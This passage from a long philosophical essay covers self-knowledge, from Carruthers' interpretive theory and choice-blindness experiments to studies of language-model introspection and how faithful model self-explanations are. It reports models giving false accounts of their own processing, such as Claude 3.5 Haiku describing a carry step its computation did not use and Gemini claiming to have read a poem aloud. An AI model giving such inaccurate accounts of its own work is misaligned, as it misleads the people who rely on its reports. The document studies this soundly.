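Carruthers thinks the dissonance experiments supply them. In his short essay, he describes students who have freely written in favor of higher tuition fees. They interpret themselves as having chosen to do something bad, and so they feel bad. When a questionnaire asks for their opinion, they imagine giving different answers and pick the one that feels right, which is the one that makes what they wrote seem harmless, and they then believe the answer they have given.

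Carruthers rejects two other explanations. He doubts that the students have really changed their minds, because there is no obvious way for a question about fees to produce a new belief. He also doubts that they remain aware of their old opinion, because then they would notice they were lying and should feel worse. He adds that when researchers offer several ways to feel better, students use whichever comes first. For example, students who are first asked how important tuition fees are tend to say they matter little, and then oppose the increase as strongly as before.

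This evidence is weaker than it looked in 2011. Carruthers calls the effects robust and says that normally only students with a free choice change their answers, but choice made no detectable difference in the large 2024 replication. The students who became slightly more favorable to the policy may also have persuaded themselves and then accurately reported their new opinion. The replication did not vary the order of the questions, so the evidence on question order still comes from the older studies.

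### Swapped photographs

A better example for Carruthers is an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice while looking at it.

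On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected. Some participants saw each pair for two seconds, some for five, and some for as long as they wanted.

Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 percent. Including people who later said they had suspected something brought the total to no more than 26 percent. Participants with unlimited time noticed more often but still missed most swaps. The similarity of the two faces made no detectable difference. When asked, 84 percent of the people who had noticed nothing said they would spot such a swap.

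Many participants explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers compared explanations of swapped and unswapped choices for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no reliable differences.

The man's explanation can't have come from noticing how he chose, because the earrings were not on the face he had chosen. He apparently looked at the photograph, took it to be the one he preferred, and found a plausible reason for preferring it. Genuine explanations may arise in the same way if they sound like his, but the similarity alone is not strong evidence, because a remembered reason and an invented one could sound alike.

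The experiment also does not show whether people knew their preferences while they were choosing. A participant may have been aware of preferring one face and then forgotten what it looked like. Most philosophers who believe in direct access claim it only for current thoughts, and they can accept that people reconstruct thoughts from a few seconds ago. On that view, the participants relied on the photograph because they trusted it more than their memory.

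Later versions reduced the role of memory. In a 2010 study, Hall, Johansson and colleagues had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas and pick one, then secretly swapped the samples before asking them to explain their choice. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even though some of the pairs were very different.

In 2012, the same group had 160 people rate their agreement with moral statements on a form that secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after they were rated. Participants then read the statements aloud and explained their ratings. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many of them argued for the opposite of their original position. Participants who disagreed with a reversed statement could have objected just by knowing what they currently thought, even if they had forgotten their original rating. The result is therefore harder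 to reconcile with direct access to beliefs, although some people may have had no firm opinion, or may have found it awkward to contradict their own form.

### Would one faculty be enough?

Carruthers also argues that his theory is economical. People already need a mindreading faculty to understand others, and it receives their own inner speech and imagery. If this faculty can account for both the successes and the failures of self-reports, there is no need to assume a second mechanism for self-knowledge. As Rimkevičius notes in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, Carruthers claims that the theory leaves few established findings unexplained and makes new predictions.

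In their 2003 book *Mindreading*, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich had already proposed a second mechanism that could be very simple. This monitoring mechanism copies a belief, puts "I believe that" in front of it, and stores the result as a new belief. If the tenant believes that the street is quiet, the mechanism gives her the belief that she believes the street is quiet. She needs no inner speech or theory of how minds work for this. Nichols and Stich assign reasoning about minds, including her explanations of her own behavior, to a separate system.

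Parsimony is a weak argument against a mechanism this simple. Carruthers has a better objection, which is that Nichols and Stich need a dual-method theory, in which people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes monitor themselves, and so have to explain when each happens. They can say that people interpret themselves when the question is about causes or dispositions, and monitor themselves when it is about current beliefs. That accounts well for Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, but not for the people who defended reversed moral statements.

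Alvin Goldman gives introspection a larger role than Carruthers does. In *Simulating Minds* (2006), he suggests that people recognize their own mental states by their internal properties, somewhat as they recognize colors by sight. On his theory, people work out what someone else will decide by imagining being in her position, letting their own decision-making run, recognizing the result as a decision, and attributing it to her. They therefore need self-knowledge to understand others, whereas Carruthers thinks people know their own minds by using their ability to understand others.

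Carruthers responds that if introspection came first or evolved separately, we might expect to find animals that know their own minds but not those of others. In 2001, Robert Hampton reported what looked like an example. Rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could choose to take a memory test for a good reward or skip it for a worse one. They did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not skip, as if they knew when they remembered the picture.

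Carruthers thinks a monkey could do this without knowing anything about its own memory. A weak memory might make the monkey less inclined to take the test, perhaps by making it anxious. In a 2022 paper, he and the psychologist David Williams developed this idea into "model-free metacognition," in which signals such as uncertainty or effort can guide behavior without the animal representing them as facts about its mind. This adds significantly to his theory because it lets people and animals regulate their own thinking without any mindreading. It doesn't change his claim about knowledge of attitudes.

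The philosopher Georges Rey defends a more modest form of introspection. He suggests that the brain may tag its representations with the role they play, such as judgment or supposition. If the tenant's sentence "I'll take the quiet one" carried a decision tag, she could tell from the tag that it expresses a decision. Her friend could not get that information by hearing the sentence.

The existence of tags wouldn't be enough to convince Carruthers, because the brain might use them to keep its own processes in order without making them available to mindreading. Rey's proposal also has to explain why people so often report attitudes they don't have. If a tag showed the people in the moral survey what they really believed, they should have objected to the reversed statements. But Rey doesn't claim that people always consult the tags, so he could treat those cases as exceptions. The two sides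 would then disagree again about when people use direct access.

### Knowing beliefs by thinking about the world

Evans's observation about the third world war challenges the interpretive sensory-access view in a different way. A woman who wonders whether she believes that whales are mammals can answer by considering whether they are. Byrne defends this as a general method of moving from "p" to "I believe that p". Carruthers accepts a similar account of perception, so it is not obvious why he rejects this one for belief.

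Carruthers answers with a dilemma, which Byrne quotes. When the woman asks herself about whales, the answer may come as a sentence in inner speech, which she then has to interpret. Or her memory may supply the answer without words or images. In that case, he says, the system that applies the rule has to detect that she has made a judgment, and this amounts to the direct inner access that the method was supposed to avoid.

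Byrne thinks the second possibility is harmless. People reason from their beliefs all the time without first detecting that they have them. For example, someone who believes that whales are mammals can infer that whales have lungs. Byrne sees no reason why she would have to detect that belief first to infer "I believe that whales are mammals."

Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek raise a related objection based on how the mindreading faculty attributes beliefs to other people. If I know that Louise is an expert on British history, I will assume that she knows the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. To do so, I have to use my own belief about the date. They conclude that the mindreading faculty has access to my beliefs and could report them directly.

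As Byrne points out, "access" is ambiguous here. The faculty may have access to what I believe, that the battle took place in 1066, without having access to the fact that I believe it. The example therefore doesn't show that the faculty monitors my beliefs. But Byrne's own method needs only the first kind of access. If the faculty can use the date to reason about Louise, it could presumably also use it to conclude that I believe the battle took place in 1066. Carruthers has to explain why it can't, and his dilemma doesn't clearly do so.

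The method doesn't extend easily to the other attitudes he discusses. Thinking about the street won't show the tenant whether she has decided to move there. His theory may therefore be easier to defend for decisions and intentions than for beliefs.

### Thoughts without words or images

If people can know their thoughts only through sensory material, they should be unable to report a thought that had none. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has collected many apparent reports of such thoughts. His subjects carry a device that beeps at random times, write down what they were experiencing just before each beep, and discuss it with an interviewer soon afterwards. Many describe "unsymbolized thinking", a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. In one case he published with Sarah Akhter in 2008, a woman was wondering whether the friend giving her a lift would come in his car or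 his truck, and she reported no words or pictures of either.

Carruthers suggests that people in these cases quickly infer their thoughts from their circumstances and behavior. A shopper staring at a price label when the device beeps can conclude that she was thinking about the price, and it will seem to her that she simply knew. This explanation is plausible for the shopper, but the woman waiting for her friend is a harder case, because her situation suggests that she might be thinking about him but not that she was comparing his vehicles.

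Carruthers could say that she overlooked a brief image of the truck, or that the question occurred to her only after the beep. There is no independent record of what she was thinking, so Hurlburt can't rule out these possibilities and Carruthers can't confirm them. But if Carruthers assumes an unnoticed image whenever someone reports none, these reports can never count against his view.

### Autism and schizophrenia

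The theory also implies that people can't lose the ability to read other minds while keeping normal knowledge of their own attitudes. Nichols and Stich thought autism was a counterexample. Many autistic people have trouble with tests of what someone else believes, but in a 1999 study by Anne Farrant and colleagues, autistic children did about as well as other children on tasks about their own memory. Three autistic adults were also able to report their inner experience using Hurlburt's method.

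Neither finding is decisive. Children may be able to answer questions about memory from what they have learned about remembering in general, without observing their own thoughts. The three adults described mainly or only visual images, and on Carruthers's theory people can report images without interpreting them. His opponents need evidence of autistic people who know their own beliefs and decisions unusually well compared with how well they understand other people's.

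More recent evidence suggests that self-knowledge and mindreading share resources. Toby Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues published three experiments in 2021. Autistic children and adolescents were less accurate than others on a task that required explicit judgments about their own knowledge, but not on an implicit task like those used with animals. Adults without autism also became less accurate on the explicit task when they did a mindreading task at the same time. People who were better at mindreading tended to be more accurate about themselves.

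These results fit Carruthers's theory, but Nichols and Stich could also explain them. A person needs the concept of knowledge to say "I know the answer", and she needs the same concept to understand what other people know. A mindreading task might interfere with her use of that concept without affecting her access to the mental state itself. The experiments also concern how well people judge their knowledge, not how they know what they have decided.

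Schizophrenia is supposed to show the opposite pattern. Some patients say that another person has put thoughts in their head or is moving their hand. Nichols and Stich attributed these reports to damaged self-monitoring in people who could still understand others. Carruthers instead follows an explanation by the psychologist Chris Frith and colleagues. The brain normally predicts how its own actions will feel and dampens the expected sensations, which is why people can hardly tickle themselves. If a patient's brain fails to predict his inner speech, it may sound to him like someone else speaking. His mindreading faculty would then be interpreting abnormal evidence in a fairly normal way.

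This explains the symptoms without a separate self-monitoring mechanism, but it doesn't show that there is none. Carruthers needs only the weaker conclusion, since he argues that the evidence contains no clear case in which people's knowledge of their own attitudes is impaired while their knowledge of other people's is intact, or the reverse.

### What the three theories predict

Carruthers agrees with Bem and with Nisbett and Wilson that people interpret themselves, but he thinks people have more evidence to interpret than the others allow. The theories therefore differ about how well an observer should be able to interpret the same person.

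| | Bem | Nisbett and Wilson | Carruthers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people have to infer | Attitudes and emotions, when internal cues are weak | Causes of their responses | Beliefs, decisions and intentions |
| What they infer it from | Their behavior and its circumstances | Causal theories and some private facts | Behavior, circumstances, inner speech, images and feelings |
| Observers who saw all the behavior | Do equally well when internal cues are weak | Do about equally well about causes, unless private facts help | Often do worse |
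| Effect of suppressing inner speech and images | None when internal cues are weak | Little effect on explanations | Less knowledge of current thoughts |

The people who chose between homes in Morris and colleagues' studies knew how much weight they gave each feature better than observers who had seen every choice. This counts against the claim that outsiders are always equally accurate, but not against Carruthers' view, because a participant may have noticed herself repeatedly thinking "too far from work" and inferred that location mattered to her.

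The theory doesn't guarantee that people know their own minds better than observers do. Byrne quotes Carruthers as saying that more evidence does not necessarily make people more reliable. A woman who hears herself think "I should really look at the kitchen" might conclude that kitchens matter to her, while an observer sees that she always chooses the cheapest home. Allen and May, in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?*, doubt that the extra sensory information clearly preserves people's greater reliability about their own minds. Byrne thinks the theory is compatible with a considerable advantage. They disagree about how informative inner speech and images usually are, which researchers could measure.

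To test the theory, researchers would have to give observers the private evidence too. They could ask people to think aloud while choosing, describe any images and feelings, and later report what they had decided and why. If equally skilled and motivated observers who had the spoken thoughts and descriptions were still much worse at identifying the decisions and reasons, the people would seem to have had some other source of information. MacCoun's study came close to this test, since some of his observers heard students think aloud, but its groups were too small to show whether this eliminated the difference between observers and students.

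Even a large study of this kind would not rule out Carruthers' view. People can't describe everything they imagine or feel, so he could always attribute their advantage to an image they failed to mention. Bem's theory has the same problem with internal cues that nobody can measure. To avoid it, a defender would have to specify in advance which sensory cues a person uses to recognize that she has made a decision, and predict that her reports will fail when an experimenter removes or falsifies those cues.

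Researchers could test Carruthers' view by finding a way to make people decide between two homes at a known moment while they repeat a string of numbers, which makes inner speech difficult, and do another task that occupies their visual imagery. The homes' descriptions and people's visible behavior would have to give no clue to the choice. If people could still say immediately and accurately which home they had decided on, before acting on the decision, Carruthers would have trouble explaining how they knew.

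## Model reports that follow a general theory

Like a person, a language model can explain what it did by applying a general theory. The model learned its theory from human writing, so its explanation will be right if the model happens to work as people do.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. It wrote six lines in rhyming couplets and listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. In the last step, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the model was most likely imitating the reports of human writers.

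A report that follows a general theory can still be right in places. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found internal activity for "rabbit" and "habit" before it started the second line. They found signs of such planning in about half the poems they examined. If Haiku had said that it picked the rhyme first, it could have been right by describing what many poets do, without any information about its own planning.

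### Typical reasoners and typical models

A general theory could be about people or about language models. The typical-reasoner hypothesis is that a model explains itself by describing what a person would normally do in its place. The typical-model hypothesis is that it describes what a language model would normally do, which it can learn from the research papers, manuals and news stories in its training text. Under both hypotheses, the report is a generic prediction that doesn't use information about the model's own processing.

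All three possibilities predict accurate reports when the model works the way people and other models do. Their predictions differ when the model is atypical, as the table shows for a model whose general theories are correct.

| How the model did the task | Report from a theory about people | Report from a theory about models | Report from its own processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As people and most models do | Right | Right | Usually right |
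| As most models do, but not people | Wrong | Right | Usually right |
| In a way unusual even for a model | Wrong | Wrong | Usually right |

Accurate reports about ordinary choices are therefore weak evidence of access. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) raises this problem for models that choose between options, because the common sense that guides a model's choices may also guide its reports about them.

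### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but when the researchers traced the computation, they found that Haiku had used a different one.

A model computes with layers of simple units called neurons. A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates what the neurons do, using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name. To learn how a feature is involved in adding numbers, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For example,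 a feature might be active whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

For a single sum, they then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced other features and the answer. They dropped features with little influence and grouped similar ones by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that seem to lead from the question to the answer.

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. It combines the final 6 and 9 as if looking them up in a memorized addition table, and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together can give the right answer without carrying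 the 1.

Haiku's explanation was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. But the graph shows no step in which it carried a 1 or added 3 and 5. The researchers found the same features whether they asked the question in conversation or entered the bare sum, so the difference in setting doesn't account for the mismatch between Haiku's explanation and its computation.

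### How far to trust the trace

The replacement model does not fully reproduce Haiku. The researchers add "error nodes" to the graph for whatever it misses, and nobody can interpret these nodes. They also take as given which earlier text Haiku draws on at each point, without explaining why. They say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that they chose to present successes, and that even these reveal only a small fraction of what Haiku does. A carry step could be missing from the graph because the method failed to find it, so the evidence that Haiku used the two paths is stronger than the evidence that it used nothing else.

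To check a graph, the researchers change the activity of some features in Haiku itself and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts. They did this for the feature that combines 6 and 9, using a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the citation should give the year as 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one that combines 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature determines the last digit (9 + 9 = 18). The feature therefore affects Haiku's answers, even in a text that never mentions addition. But this test supports only the path for the last digit and can't rule out a carry somewhere else.

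Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through weight adjustments that make its answers more accurate. Those adjustments need not produce the method people describe.

On a more charitable reading, Haiku may have treated the question as a request for a standard method. People asked how they got an answer often show that it is correct instead of recounting what they did. A pupil who worked out 36 + 60 − 1 in her head might still write down the carry if a teacher asked for her working. If Haiku did the same, its reply was still false as a description of its processing, but we can learn less from it about what information the model could have used if the researchers had asked differently.

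The reply fits the typical-reasoner hypothesis better than the typical-model hypothesis. Haiku's training text can't have included the research on its two paths, because Anthropic published it five months after releasing the model. A newer model's training text may well include this research, so that model could answer that language models add by parallel paths. The answer would be correct if the newer model adds as Haiku does, but the model could give it without any information about its own processing. To test a newer model, researchers would have to trace that model's addition too.

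### Later studies of addition

Later research shows that some models may use carries when they add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that models process each digit position with largely independent circuits, and that separate mechanisms probably handle the carries. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read carries from the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about carries, but not that the model uses it.

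*The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers carries from a model's mistakes. It concludes that the model lost a carry if a digit in the answer is one too low, and that it added a carry that wasn't there if the digit is one too high. This assumes that the model usually adds the digits in each column correctly.

Other evidence suggests that models have no general procedure for addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) cites work that found a "bag of heuristics" instead. It also describes a small Llama model, fine-tuned on arithmetic, whose internal activity clearly encoded the last digit of each number being added but barely encoded that of the sum. "I carried the 1" could therefore be roughly true of one model and false of another. These studies are about how models add, and don't show whether newer models describe their adding any better than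 Haiku did.

Unlike Haiku, which mentioned its carry only after answering, some models write out their carries first. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines how such a model's computation depends on the carry. In written-out sums of four-digit numbers, the researchers changed the carry into a column and kept the rest of the arithmetic the same.

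### Guessing one's own temperature

Asking about something that people don't have helps separate the typical-model hypothesis from the typical-reasoner hypothesis. Comșa and Shanahan chose sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The model gives every possible next word a score, and the program that runs it turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature T, a word with score z has probability e^(z/T) divided by the sum of that expression over all possible words.

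Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "Elephants are" and has only two options, "large" with a score of 2 and "whimsical" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it will pick "large" about 88 percent of the time, and at 1.5 about 66 percent. Text written at a high temperature therefore tends to be stranger.

The temperature takes effect after the model has scored the words, so the model has no direct access to it. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one, and its answers sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. They got better answers by asking it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered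 "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents", and answered "high".

Comșa and Shanahan count these correct answers as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature influenced the sentence and the sentence influenced the answer. They see no such link in the elephant poem, where the model's account probably came from human writers. They acknowledge that Gemini was sometimes wrong, and say they offered the examples to clarify a concept, not to measure accuracy.

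Song and colleagues suspected that the models were judging how creative the sentence was. In their first study, they asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*). Each prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. The researchers ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 runs per model.

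The word "crazy" or "factual" largely determined the answer. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The subject mattered less, though three of the four models reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

These reports fit the typical-model hypothesis. Models generally write stranger sentences at high temperatures, but these sentences were strange because the user had asked for strangeness. The models attributed the strangeness to their temperature even though the request was in their context. Bem's observers were more careful, giving less weight to Bob Downing's praise of the tasks when they knew he had been paid $20 for it.

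### Self-reflection compared with outside judges

The second study was an observer comparison. Song and colleagues took the sentences that the models had written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared three ways of judging the temperature:

- **Self-reflection:** a model writes a sentence and then judges its own temperature.
- **Same-model prediction:** the same model sees the sentence as a piece of text by an unnamed language model, learns what kind of sentence the user had asked for, and judges the temperature.
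- **Prediction by other models:** a different model makes the same judgment from the same information.

The same-model comparison matters because a model's own word probabilities might give it useful private evidence. If a sentence is full of words to which the model assigns low probability, the sentence was probably generated at a high temperature. Another model would assign somewhat different probabilities and might judge the temperature less accurately.

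Neither self-reflection nor prediction was more accurate than chance, which was about 50 percent because the study used equal numbers of low and high settings. Self-reflection was no more accurate than prediction by other models, and models judged their own sentences no better than those of others. Song and colleagues report that the outside models did no better than chance, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes this result as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature.

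The design partly explains the low accuracy. A judge who always answers "high" for crazy sentences and "low" for factual ones will be right half the time on both. If that judge also judged 80 percent of the sentences requested without an adjective correctly, its overall accuracy would be (50 + 50 + 80) / 3 = 60 percent. So it may still be possible to infer temperature from ordinary text. The result does count against privileged access, because a model with reliable information about its own temperature could have ignored the style and answered correctly.

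But the prompt for self-reflection told the models to judge their temperature "given the sentence you wrote", so a model with another source of information might not have used it. Temperature is also unusually hard for a model to know about, since it affects the model only through the words that come out. The failure is weak evidence about reports on the steps a model takes to reach an answer, because those steps do take place inside the model.

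### Definitions that include or exclude inference

The two groups disagree more about terminology than about what happened. Comșa and Shanahan chose a permissive definition partly because some theories of human introspection, like Carruthers's, are also permissive. They add that a model could reason about its own text in a hidden reasoning trace, which they compare to a person's inner monologue.

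Song and colleagues reply that a report is useful mainly when it lets us do without an outside evaluator. If the model reads its own sentence and guesses, we could give the sentence to another model instead. Moving the sentence into a hidden trace doesn't help, because someone else could still prompt the model for a sentence and judge that. But Song and colleagues would say a model introspects if it could easily read its temperature from an internal configuration that an outsider would need much more effort to probe. The philosopher Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, also finds a lightweight account too permissive, though the version she criticizes requires a system to represent its own mental states in a way that can guide its behavior.

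In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026), who led the research on Haiku, proposes stricter criteria. A report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes. This influence must not pass through text the model has already produced, and the model must represent the state internally as its own before reporting it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) likewise argue that privileged access is necessary but not enough. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a model's internal activity exceeded some level. Such a rule could detect tampering reliably without representing anything about the model's states.

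| | What a report needs to count as introspection | Correct temperature guess from one's own sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comșa and Shanahan | Accuracy and a causal link from the state to the report | Counts |
| Song and colleagues | More reliability than an outsider could achieve with no more computation | Doesn't count, because an outsider can read the sentence |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, dependence on the state, an internal route and an internal representation of the state | Doesn't count, because the route passes through the model's output |
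| Singh and colleagues | Information that the input doesn't provide, and a representation of the model's own states | Doesn't count, because the sentence provides the clues |

Singh and colleagues also show how hard it is to exclude public clues. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences about everyday actions with labels that the researchers had calculated from its own internal activity. It then had to predict the labels of new sentences. For labels that followed the main pattern of variation in that activity, the model's success isn't clear evidence that it had access to the activity, because a simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues created labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

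### Different reports by the same model

Haiku's mistake about addition is good evidence that it used a general theory in that case, but not that it always does. People who are wrong about why they liked a job applicant can still know what they had for breakfast. Models may also differ, and a model may have access to some of its states but not others.

Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the internal activity of newer Claude models and asked them whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. A model can't use a theory of what models usually do to work out which concept a researcher has just added, so at least some of these reports must have had another source.

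Even Haiku's statements about what it knows depend partly on its internal states. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it answered that it could find no record of him. They found features for knowing an answer and for being unable to answer. Features for famous people such as Michael Jordan activate the first kind and suppress the second. By changing these features, the researchers could make Haiku behave as if it knew things it did not, or the reverse. Haiku may only be guessing that it knows more about people with familiar names, but that guess depends on which names are familiar to Haiku, not just on what people or models in general would know.

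## Whether explanations help predict a model

Lindsey and colleagues could compare Haiku's account of how it adds with a trace of the computation, but such traces take a lot of work and often reveal little. An easier way to check a self-explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. If a model says it turned down a loan application because of the applicant's debts, a reader should expect a different answer for a similar applicant without debts.

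An explanation that supports such predictions has counterfactual simulatability. To measure this, researchers go through four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers change the question to produce a counterfactual.
3. A predictor, who may be a person or another model, reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and guesses how the model will answer the counterfactual.
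4. The model answers the counterfactual, and the researchers check the guess.

Nobody has to know what happened inside the model. The researchers need only its answers.

### Eagles, penguins and pork

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this test to explanations that models write freely in ordinary language, and say they were the first to do so. In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader will then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers questions about birds.

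GPT-4 did something similar. It answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when the researchers asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no.

Chen and colleagues score explanations in two ways. Let C* be the set of counterfactuals for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) the predictor's guess for counterfactual x′, and o(x′) the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of correct guesses:

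precision = (number of x′ in C* with h(x′) = o(x′)) / |C*|

Generality measures how varied these counterfactuals are. If α(x′, x″) is the similarity between two of them, from 0 to 1, then:

generality = 1 − (average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs in C*)

Suppose an explanation implies answers to three counterfactuals and the predictor guesses two of them correctly, so precision is 2/3. If the three possible pairs of counterfactuals have similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, generality is one minus their average of 0.3, or 0.7. An explanation that humans don't eat meat would score higher on generality than one that Muslims don't eat pork, because it applies to a wider range of questions.

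It is not always clear whether an explanation implies an answer to another question. One model's explanation for why monkeys don't outlive humans was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because the model evidently compares lifespans. Others pointed out that the explanation didn't include the lifespan of turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues told annotators to treat the task as one of logical implication, and to use common sense only for what the explanation left out.

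Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. It was about 86 percent for GPT-3.5 and 92 percent for GPT-4 on choices between two replies to an online post. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made little difference.

Both models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The study also found that an explanation's precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found it (a correlation of about .01 to .02). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about .38, so the ratings were not just random. Plausible explanations may therefore be no more useful than implausible ones for predicting the model's behavior.

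### What the predictor already knew

Precision can be high even if the explanation contributes nothing. Suppose a model's answer is that pork is hard to find in Casablanca, and a predictor has to guess whether the model will give the same answer about Riyadh. Anyone who knows a little about Saudi Arabia can predict this without reading the explanation. In a yes-or-no task, even a predictor who flips a coin will be right half the time. Researchers therefore need a baseline in which the same predictor guesses without seeing the explanation.

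Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used such a baseline, but their predictors had to guess the model's answer to the same question its explanation addressed. An explanation can help with that just by revealing the answer. For example, if the question is whether a whale has lungs, the explanation "It breathes air, so it must" shows that the model answered yes.

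To deal with this, they also checked whether the predictor could work out the answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. If it could, they classified the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the average improvement over the baseline separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and took the plain average of the two results:

LAS = ½ × (average improvement for leaking explanations + average improvement for the others)

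Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy on their questions from 50 to 95 percent, while the other 20 lower it from 60 to 55 percent. Overall accuracy rises by 35 points, from 52 to 87 percent, but the adjusted score is (45 − 5)/2 = 20 points because it gives the two groups equal weight. Hase and colleagues did not consider leaking explanations bad in themselves, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious.

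Counterfactual questions avoid the most obvious leaks because the model wrote its explanation for a different question. The baseline predictor should still see the model's original answer, or the explanation will get credit for revealing that answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this kind of baseline. They measure the help that explanations provide with two formulas:

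simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

normalized simulatability gain (NSG) = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If a predictor gets 70 of 100 counterfactuals right without the explanation and 79 right with it, the gain is 9 points. The largest possible gain is 30 points, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. The 9 points are a net gain, so the predictor may have corrected 12 wrong guesses and changed 3 right ones to wrong.

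An NSG of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it made no net difference, and a negative value means it made the predictions less accurate overall. The same 9 points would give an NSG of 0.75 if the predictor had started at 88 percent. With a baseline that high, a few lucky guesses can change the NSG a lot.

### Patients, employees and pedestrians

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, from very small ones that anyone can download to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions about cases from seven well-known datasets. Three datasets covered heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The others covered employees who might quit, people's incomes, a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In a typical question, the model read that a man in his forties had chest pain and normal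 cholesterol, along with about six other details, and had to say whether he had heart disease.

Most of the counterfactuals were other real cases from the same dataset that differed from the original in one or two details. Earlier researchers had often inserted random words or asked a model to invent changes, which can produce patients whose details make no medical sense. Mayne and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and had five other models make the predictions. On average, explanations from each of the 18 models improved the predictions.

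| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest NSG) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest NSG) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
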